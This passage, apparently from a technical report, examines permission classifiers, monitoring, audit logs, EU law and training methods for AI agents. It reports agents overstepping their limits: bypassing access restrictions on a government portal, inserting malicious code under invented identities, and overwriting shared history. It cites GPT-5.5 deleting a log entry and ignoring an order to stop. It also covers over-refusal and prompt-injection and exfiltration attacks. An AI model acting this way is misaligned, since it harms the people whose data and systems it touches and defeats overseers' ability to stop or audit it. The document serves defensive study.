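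The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's messages because they might include an argument that the user had implicitly approved an action, which could lead the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, where planted instructions are most likely to be. If a file contains an instruction to post secret keys to a web address, the classifier can block the post without receiving the file's contents, because the user never asked for it.

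This protection can also withhold information that the classifier needs. In the auditor task, the classifier would receive the manager's request and a call that sends the summary to Bob, without the email that suggested Bob, so it would have good grounds to block the call. But if the assistant had looked up Alice's address in the company directory, the classifier would not receive the directory entry either, and it couldn't tell a correct address from an invented one.

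Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

The agent still reads tool results, so a separate probe scans them first. If the content looks like an attack, the probe leaves it in the prompt but adds a message warning the agent to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request.

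### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google's User Alignment Critic works similarly. According to Parker, it receives only metadata about each proposed action and can veto the action. After a veto, the agent gets feedback and can plan again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. A variant of the critic vets new sites before Chrome's agent visits them.

The critic mainly checks whether an action serves the user's stated goal, so it tests relevance more than authorisation. Chrome partly fills this gap by asking the user. The agent needs confirmation before it visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and permission before Chrome signs in with a saved password. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent "will try to pause" and ask. This last safeguard seems less reliable than the list of sites, because it depends on recognising that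 a click will send a message.

Chrome is also stricter than auto mode about suspected injections, because its injection classifier can block an action, whereas Anthropic's probe only adds a warning. Parker gives no error rates for the critic, so its accuracy cannot be compared with auto mode's.

### Fewer false blocks, more misses

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March. The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the *false-block rate* is the share of harmless actions that it blocks.

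| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first stage has flagged. It can release an action but cannot add a block, so it can only lower the false-block rate and raise the miss rate. The published figures imply that it released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had flagged, and about 11% of the dangerous ones:

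harmless actions released = 1 − 0.4/8.5 ≈ 95%

dangerous actions released = 1 − (100 − 17)/(100 − 6.6) ≈ 11%

This tradeoff is reasonable for everyday programming, because the first stage alone would block about one harmless action in twelve. It is much less attractive for an agent that can delete customer records, because one missed harmful action could do more damage than hundreds of interruptions.

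In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

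The 17% is a rough estimate from a small sample, about 9 misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed.

### When most blocked actions are harmless

Even a low false-block rate can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. Let p be the share of actions that are dangerous, f the false-block rate and m the miss rate. The share of blocked actions that are harmless is

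(1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + p(1 − m)]

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. In Anthropic's March figures, the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones. At those rates, it would block 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Of the 483 blocked actions, 83% would be harmless. With the first stage alone, that share would be 99%. The 1 in 1,000 rate is an assumption, and a company whose agents took dangerous actions more often would get fewer false alarms for each dangerous action blocked.

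This makes it hard to judge a classifier by how many actions it blocks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless actions would still have roughly a 10% chance of at least one denial. Better evidence comes from Gusto engineer Chad Kunsman, who said that when auto mode intervened, the agent had been drifting from the original request.

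False blocks are tolerable in auto mode mainly because the agent usually finds another way to continue, and the user never has to read an alert.

### Comparing people with the classifier

Anthropic's August post reports an experiment that compared auto mode with manual approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared these responses with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

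| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. They also added little to the classifier, catching only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed.

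The gap is too large to dismiss, but the 13.6% figure may not describe developers at work. The testers were in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The dangerous commands were also obvious, which should have helped the testers but meant that the classifier was not tested on its known weakness, judging whether a vague request covers a particular action. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

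Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions were real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

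Some users of auto mode still make certain decisions themselves. Kunsman checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. With this setting, the finance manager would still have to confirm the email to the auditor. People will probably read these requests more carefully if they get two a day instead of two hundred.

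### Changes to auto mode since March

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings. Apollo then tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never received. Of these attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

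Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This slightly overstates the improvement, because one of the sets contains the attacks that Anthropic had worked from. It is also weak evidence about overeager actions, since the malicious attacks Apollo wrote look different from a well-meant deletion.

The classifier originally received only messages and tool calls, but it now also receives some facts from other sources. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the state of the repository. Before the agent uploads code, the software checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. An attacker would find it harder to falsify these facts than to plant a sentence in an email.

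Anthropic also added "hard denies", a category of actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, that the classifier should never approve, even when the user asks. To run such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or type the command themselves. The enforcement is only partly hard, because the classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs in the category.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules. Claude Sonnet 5 has replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the default classifier, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers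 now review the actions. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks it. The documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Independent researchers have measured much higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for routine technical chores, such as cancelling stale jobs on a shared computing cluster or deleting old files, and put forbidden targets next to permitted ones. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the cluster also contains other people's jobs with similar names. An answer key lists which targets the agent may touch.

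Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 that were unauthorised, a miss rate of 81.0%.

| Actions | Unauthorised | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions that the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The first problem is that 93 actions, including those 51, never reached the classifier. The simulated projects kept their lists of jobs and of stored files in ordinary files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the list instead, and auto mode allows such edits without review. The agent did this to complete the deletion, not to evade anything. Anderson's panel had required a system to invoke its monitor every time because of gaps like this.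 In practice, the gap matters more when a project folder contains files that control live systems. Most source code doesn't control them until somebody deploys it, but configuration files sometimes do.

The second problem is the 70.3% miss rate on actions that the classifier did review. The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it reviewed, so greater leniency doesn't explain the misses. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work and theirs concentrate on actions near the limit of what a user has authorised. They tested one agent model on simulated systems and used another model to judge the actions. The judge agreed with a human checker in 44 of 50 sampled cases.

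A repeat of the test in November suggests that the classifier did not cause many of these misses. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code, on OpenAI's Codex and on Alibaba's Qwen Code. Among actions that reached each product's reviewing model, the miss rates were 54% for Claude Code, 93% for Codex and 80% for Qwen Code. Codex blocked 7% of the unauthorised actions and 10% of the authorised ones, which is no better than blocking at random.

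Yang and colleagues then looked for the rule that each unauthorised action had broken. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Ji and colleagues had described their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request, but those limits include phrases such as "the workbench lane", which a reader without the key would have to guess means the development queue.

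Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request, saying whose objects the agent could change and in which environment and component. With that sentence added, the same models made far better decisions about the same actions.

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
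| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The 67% for Claude Code differs from the earlier 54% because the classifier doesn't always classify the same action the same way. On three occasions it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions, so these figures can't show whether auto mode has improved since April.

A more capable reviewing model did not make up for an unclear request. Replacing Claude Code's classifier with the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 cut misses from 10 to 1, but only because Opus 5.5 refused all 197 second-stage questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks rose from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

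Once the scope was explicit, hiding tool results made reviewers miss more unauthorised actions. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. In a common test across nine models with the scope stated, reviewers missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations without such results and 4% with them. Anthropic accepted this weakness in exchange for resistance to planted instructions. Supplying verified facts about the target, such as its owner, might prevent most of these misses without exposing the classifier to raw text.

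Codex's reviewing model rates how well the user has authorised an action and how much damage it could do. Even when the scope was stated, the model approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and medium risk, usually because the damage seemed limited or reversible. That damage might still be serious for someone else, such as a colleague whose files were deleted.

The clearer requests helped the agents even more than they helped the reviewers. In 384 runs of the full tasks with the scope stated, across all three products, no agent proposed an unauthorised action. But the sentences stating the scope came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A real user would have to think of the same limits unprompted, or the agent would have to ask. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying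 questions. That suits a user who wants to leave the agent alone for hours, but it removes an obvious chance to clarify an ambiguous request.

### Whether guardrail models respect permission

Reviewing models might also rely on how dangerous an action looks and ignore who has permitted it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by keeping the action fixed and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee holds a valid delegation and forbidden after a manager withdraws it. Three security experts labelled the scenarios. Each of the 50 has two allowed versions and two forbidden ones, so a reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets half of the versions wrong.

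They tested eight configurations on 160 of these cases. The two that made no mistakes were Qwen3.5-27B, a general model that reasons before answering, and gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that checks material against a written policy. Qwen3Guard approved 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. It filters harmful content, and a refund contains none, even when the employee isn't allowed to issue it. Putting such a filter in front of an agent therefore does little to prevent unauthorised actions.

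The perfect scores are consistent with the results of Yang and colleagues, since each case supplied the complete policy and evidence. On a harder set of 1,215 requests from public access-control examples, Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1% correctly. Its only wrong approval let a user open a folder because that user owned a document inside it. Gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests.

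Some forbidden actions were blocked only because the model's answer was unreadable. When Jing and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3.5-9B to set out its reasons in a fixed format, none of the 80 forbidden actions went through, but the model had correctly refused only 22 of them. In the other 58 cases, its answer was so badly formatted that the software couldn't read it and blocked the action by default. The same fault stopped most lawful requests, and only 10 of 80 went through. After the researchers forced the output into the right format, 71 lawful requests succeeded and still no forbidden ones did. Blocking on an unreadable answer is the safe choice, but a test that counts only blocked actions will count these formatting failures as correct refusals.

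A second reviewer can help or hurt, depending on which errors the first one makes. In the set of 1,215 requests, Qwen3.5-9B alone approved 261 forbidden requests. Requiring Qwen3.5-27B to agree removed 260 of these errors but also blocked 8 lawful requests that Qwen3.5-9B had approved. When gpt-oss-safeguard had to confirm the decisions of Qwen3.5-27B, it rejected the one forbidden request that Qwen3.5-27B had approved, but also 171 lawful ones.

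## Monitoring, records and accountability

Every check lets some harmful actions through, either because a reviewer misjudges a request or because nobody wrote a rule for the case, so companies also monitor their agents. A check approves or blocks one action before it runs, while monitoring covers actions that are running or have finished. Monitoring comes too late to prevent those actions, but it can reveal problems that are visible only across several of them.

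### What monitoring can catch

An agent can leak data through permitted actions alone. Suppose the finance assistant may query sales totals but not individual accounts. It requests the total for a region, which is €480,000, and then the same total without one customer, which is €455,000. Both queries are allowed, but the difference reveals that the customer spent €25,000. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns of "silent leakages", in which partial outputs let someone reconstruct confidential information, according to Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*.

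Data can also leak slowly. An agent that may export 50 customer records at a time, and does so 40 times a day, copies 10,000 records in a working week. An enforcement point that keeps a running count could prevent this, but only if somebody has set a weekly limit. People often discover that they need one by reviewing what the agent has already done.

A check also cannot detect a fault in the policy it enforces. If the rules let the assistant send Alice the redundancy discussion along with the summary, the check will approve that email every quarter until a person notices that she is receiving the discussion.

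If staff monitor an agent during a task, they can at least stop it before it finishes. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to win over the project's maintainer. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within an hour. In another case, on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines bypassed access restrictions on an Australian government portal and reached non-public files. The agency concerned, Services Australia, was not notified until September 10.

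### Why detection cannot recall data

Fast detection helps most when a leak is still going on. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that detection and response took an average of 15 hours in a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix. An agent that sends out ten customer records a minute would release 9,000 in that time, compared with 600 in one hour.

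If the agent puts the whole ledger in one email to Bob, a fast response makes little difference. The company can ask Bob to delete the message, but it can't check that he has. It could make a leaked password useless by changing it, but there is no similar fix for a leaked record of a customer's debt.

Some systems allow a short time to cancel a release of data. A mail gateway can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, or the assistant can send a link that the company can disable before anyone opens it. Both postpone the release, so they are late checks before the action.

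### What a usable record holds

To investigate a disclosure, a company needs to know who asked for what, which agent acted, what it did and why the system allowed it. Goli, an AI engineer at Capital One, recommends recording the agent's own identity, the permissions in force at that moment, the policy version, the inputs to the decision and any human approval. The record should also link each action to the material the agent had read beforehand. An investigator who sees only "email sent by finance-assistant" can't tell whether the agent was overeager or followed a planted instruction.

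Suppose Alice writes back to the manager that her quarterly summary contains a paragraph about redundancies. The company labels internal mail as trusted and uses the looser flow rule described earlier, under which a trusted action *or* a permitted flow is enough. The log contains these three entries, all for the same manager, the same agent and version 14 of the policy:

| Time | Tool call and arguments | Prompt's label after the call | Decision | Effect |
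|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:01 | `read_database("quarter_totals")` | Trusted; manager, treasurer, Alice | Allow | Returned the totals |
| 14:02 | `search_mail(folder="finance", query="quarter")` | Trusted; manager, treasurer | Allow | Returned three internal emails, one about redundancies |
| 14:07 | `send_email(to="alice@auditor.example", attachment="summary")` | Trusted; manager, treasurer | Allow, because only trusted data influenced the message | Delivered |

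An investigator would start from the delivered email and work backwards:

1. The address is correct and appears in the manager's grant, so the assistant did not choose the wrong recipient.
2. Alice was a permitted reader at 14:01 but not at 14:02. The redundancy email removed her from the list.
3. Every item in the prompt came from inside the company. An outsider's instruction is therefore unlikely, unless someone had pasted outside text into an internal email.
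4. The manager had asked only for the quarter's figures. The assistant added the paragraph on its own initiative, which makes this an overeager action.
5. The system allowed the email under the first half of the rule, although it failed the second half. The fault lies in version 14 of the policy.

The company can now require both conditions, and it can search the log for every other message that passed only because its sources were trusted. Without the labels and the policy version, it would know about one bad email but couldn't find the rest. The company can't tell from the log why the model included the redundancies in the summary. The model may have written down a reason, but that explanation is also model output and may be wrong.

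The agent must not be able to edit the log. In one of the simulated runs by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 deleted the line that recorded a transfer to the founder. The enforcement point should therefore write the entries, to a place where the agent has no access. A company can also make tampering visible by chaining the entries together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th entry and H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that changes if the data change. Altering an old entry changes every later code. If the company stores the latest code somewhere else, it can detect the change by recomputing the chain and comparing the results.

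### Scanning, anomaly detection and triage

*Data-loss prevention* software scans content leaving a company, for example at the mail gateway, and can block a message or only raise an alert. The simplest scans look for patterns, such as the format of a payment card number. The last digit of a card number is a check digit calculated from the others, so the software can rule out about nine in ten random digit strings of the right length. Other scans compare the message with the company's own data. The software stores hashes of customers' account numbers, or of overlapping runs of words from confidential documents, then hashes outgoing text in the same way and looks for matches.

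These methods work best on data copied unchanged, but an agent tends to rewrite what it reads. A sentence in the summary such as "About forty posts will go in March" may share no run of words with the original discussion, and it contains no number that the scanner can match. A flow label would still cover that sentence.

*Anomaly detection* compares an agent's behaviour with what is normal for it. If the assistant reads an average of μ records a day, with a standard deviation of σ, the software can score a day on which it reads x records as

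z = (x − μ)/σ

and raise an alert when z exceeds 3, for example. With an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 30, the alert comes above 210 records. If the assistant read all 5,000 customer accounts in an afternoon, it would stand out at once. If it read an extra 50 a day, it would finish in 100 days and mostly stay below the threshold. Legitimate work can exceed the threshold too, since a finance assistant probably reads far more at the end of a quarter.

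Somebody then has to decide which alerts matter, a process called *triage*. Sensible criteria include how sensitive the data are, whether they have left the company and whether the agent is still running. False alarms take more human time here than in Claude Code's auto mode, because a person has to look into each one. If the 483 blocks in the earlier example were alerts, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 80 hours, most of them spent on harmless actions. A model can sort the alerts first, but if it reads raw log entries, it also reads any instructions that an attacker has planted in them.

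When an alert turns out to be serious, Goli recommends a tested procedure for halting the agent, revoking its credentials and cancelling its queued actions. A company needs all three steps because, after the agent stops, a second agent may still hold a valid token and a scheduled email may still go out.

### What deployed products disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information about 30 widely used agents, as of December 31, 2025. The index has eight safety fields for each agent, and they found no public information for 135 of these 240 fields.

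| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

These figures measure what developers disclose, so a product with an empty field may have the safeguard without documenting it. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on the entries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the eight fields include guardrails, sandboxing, several kinds of evaluation and known incidents. They leave out monitoring, which the Index covers separately.

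Still, a company choosing an agent has little information besides the developer's documentation. Nine of the 30 agents had no documented guardrails. Eight had documented limits on what their tools could do, and seven had documented defences against prompt injection. Developers described sandboxing or similar isolation for nine, mostly coding tools and browser agents. Enterprise products are the most likely to handle a company's records, but for seven of the 13, the documentation described only guardrails that customers could set up themselves, with no sandboxing.

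Ten agents gave users detailed traces of their actions. Another six showed summaries of the model's reasoning without detailed tool calls, which would not be enough to reconstruct the email to Alice. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that act autonomously had none. On some enterprise platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Products have changed since the Index closed, including the release of Claude Code's auto mode.

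### How much companies can audit

A survey from October 2026 suggests that many companies could not carry out the investigation described above. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Illumio sponsored the survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). The company sells security software that restricts which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits if companies worry about what their agents can reach.

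The 70% is less dramatic than it sounds because it would include a company that stopped requiring approval for one minor action but still required it for everything important. The 49% is more informative because 84% of the same respondents claimed visibility into how AI accesses their data and systems, so at least 35% claimed visibility without being able to audit every action.

About a quarter of respondents reported that AI had accessed data it should not have. The true share may be higher, since a company that can't audit its agents will miss some cases. Similarly, fewer than half of the more than 300 security executives surveyed for Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* could confidently say where their agents were, what the agents could access or what they were authorised to do. Okta sells identity management, so it too has an interest in the result.

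In the Illumio survey, 69% of respondents agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat, but only 25% named an explicit definition of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that organisations put off strict limits until they understand an agent better, but rarely reach that point.

### Who is responsible for what

The developer trains the model, while the deployer decides which data the agent can reach, sets the policy and keeps the logs. A third company often sits between them. HubSpot, for example, sells a tool for building business agents that run on OpenAI's models, and its customers decide which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform cannot anticipate every use and that the customer cannot inspect the model's underlying behaviour.

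After the email to Alice, the company could correct its flow rule itself, but it could not retrain the model to leave out irrelevant personnel matters. The model's developer could retrain it, but may never learn of the case unless the company shares a log full of confidential material.

Nandakumara argues that the organisation that deploys an agent is responsible for what it does, and that the vendor is "never the answer". This is a useful working assumption for deployers, because only the deployer can narrow the agent's access. But it overstates the law, at least in the EU, where the AI Act gives duties to both vendors and deployers.

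### Duties under EU law

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, already applies to an agent that handles personal data, such as customers' names. Most duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which will usually be the deployer. The controller may collect and process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, according to the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR*. It may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. It must also protect the data against unauthorised use and be able to show that it follows these principles, according to *Data Protection Principles* from the Maltese regulator, the IDPC.

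The GDPR requires controllers to keep a general register of their processing, including its purposes and the categories of recipients, and to document any breach of personal data. It does not require a log of every tool call, but a log of the agent's actions is the obvious way to show what happened to a particular customer's data.

These rules may change. On October 21, 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a position on amending the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the agreement did not itself change the law.

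The AI Act contains much more specific duties, but they cover only high-risk systems and do not apply yet. Under *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers to monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* (Mishcon de Reya) sets the same minimum for logs controlled by providers, the companies that develop the system or put it on the market under their own name.

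A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The list includes sorting CVs and scoring people's credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. An assistant that summarises accounts for an auditor would probably not count as high-risk, so its owner would have no duty to log under these articles even after 2027.

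### Logs as a store of sensitive data

A complete log of the finance assistant's activity would contain the emails it read, the totals it retrieved and the drafts it wrote. Anyone who broke into the log would find the data that the access rules were meant to protect, all in one place. The log would also show what the manager asked for and when, so it could be used to monitor employees.

The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) treats operational logs as a "shadow memory" that helps with audits but could enable "hyper-surveillance" of users, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI*. Keeping data "just in case" can also conflict with data minimisation, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*. The law firm Osborne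 Clarke notes that if a customer asks for a copy of their data or asks to have it erased, the company may have to search the agent's prompts and intermediate results too.

The AEPD recommends limiting what goes into logs, setting retention periods and *pseudonymising* the records, which means replacing names and account numbers with codes. An ordinary hash protects a nine-digit account number poorly, because a thief can hash all billion possibilities and look up the match. A keyed hash such as HMAC prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The company can also restrict who may read the log and record each time someone does.

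The log can often identify data without storing its contents. For the search at 14:02, it could store the identifiers and labels of the three emails, while the emails stay in the mailbox under their usual access rules. This works only if the originals are kept unchanged. For material that exists nowhere else, such as the summary's exact text, the company can keep an encrypted copy outside the log and put only a keyed hash of it in the entry.

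That arrangement also lets the company erase personal data without breaking the chain of hashes. When the retention period ends, it deletes the copy and the key and leaves the entry unchanged. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, so a shorter period may sometimes be lawful. After the deletion, the company can still show that the assistant emailed Alice at 14:07 under version 14 of the policy, but it can no longer check what the summary contained.

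## What training the model contributes, and whether it could be enough

The company's rules allowed the assistant to email Alice, but whether the email mentioned redundancies depended on how the developers had trained the model.

### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI trains its models on an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks the sources of text in a prompt. In the original version, from 2024, the provider's system message came first, the user's message second and tool results last. OpenAI later added a role for developers who build products on its models. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the current order as

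system ≻ developer ≻ user ≻ tool

They define the hierarchy as a filter on possible responses. B₀ is the set of all responses, and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the developer's message allows the assistant to email only the auditing firm. The manager's request to write to Alice is compatible with that restriction, so the model should follow both. An instruction to copy in Bob, contained in a customer's email, conflicts with the restriction, so the model should ignore it. But without the restriction, copying in Bob contradicts no explicit instruction, and the formula, read literally, would allow it. OpenAI classes tool results as untrusted, so its models might well refuse anyway, but the refusal would depend on how they interpret the manager's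 request.

To train this behaviour, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues wrote tasks that are easy apart from the conflict. In one, the system message contains a secret PIN and an instruction never to reveal it. A second model writes a user message meant to extract the PIN, tries it on the model in training and revises it. A short program then checks the response, and the model in training gets a reward if the PIN is absent. A program is safer than a language model judge because the model in training could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

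A model could also earn this reward by refusing every request that mentions a PIN. Other examples therefore contain harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, such as one for a made-up PIN to use in testing. The model fails these if it refuses. Without these examples, the model's helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

### Training on planted instructions

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, describe a method from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, that trains a model to ignore instructions in data. They take an ordinary request with some data, insert an unrelated request into the data, and pair a preferred answer with a rejected one:

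| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Trusted instruction | Provide a recipe for the dish named in the data |
| Untrusted data | The word "omelette", followed by a question about the origins of yoga |
| Preferred answer | An omelette recipe |
| Rejected answer | A history of yoga |

The history of yoga is harmless, and it is wrong only because the question came from the data. Training minimises this loss for each example:

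loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀ is the same probability before this training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely, and the history of yoga less likely, than they were under the original model.

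An earlier version of the method, SecAlign, always put the inserted request at the end of the data. Models then learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it was the user's own. One model returned an empty answer to a plain request to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. When Chen and colleagues put about half of the inserted requests at the beginning, the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed rose from 15.5% to 84.5%.

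The completed training reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The training examples were general requests like the one for a recipe, so the model's resistance to attacks extended to agent tasks it had not been trained on.

### Written principles

Developers also guide training with documents that describe how they want a model to behave. The best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both ask the model to treat instructions in documents and tool results as information, to respect limits on what it may reveal, and not to undermine human oversight. Oversight matters for data because people can halt a leak partway through if the agent accepts an order to stop. In the founder simulation, GPT-5.5 instead carried on and wrote to the investors.

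Such principles cover far more situations than a list of forbidden actions could. But because they are general, the model still has to work out what "confidential" means for a particular document and reader.

### What counts as appropriate disclosure

Research on agents usually defines appropriate disclosure through *contextual integrity*, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard framework. Under this theory, no kind of information is private in all circumstances. A disclosure is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting where it happens. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists the five parameters that describe a flow of information. The table applies them to two items from the finance folder.

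| Parameter | Quarterly totals | Redundancy plan |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company | Employees who may lose their jobs |
| Sender | The manager, through the assistant | The manager, through the assistant |
| Recipient | Alice | Alice |
| Type of information | Revenue and costs | Employment plans |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which it may pass) | The auditor may have the figures she needs for the audit | Those who know must keep it confidential until the announcement |

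Both disclosures have the same sender and recipient, but only the first is appropriate. The second could also be appropriate if Alice were auditing the money set aside for redundancy payments. So a model needs to know why Alice is receiving the summary, as well as who she is.

### How often agents share too much

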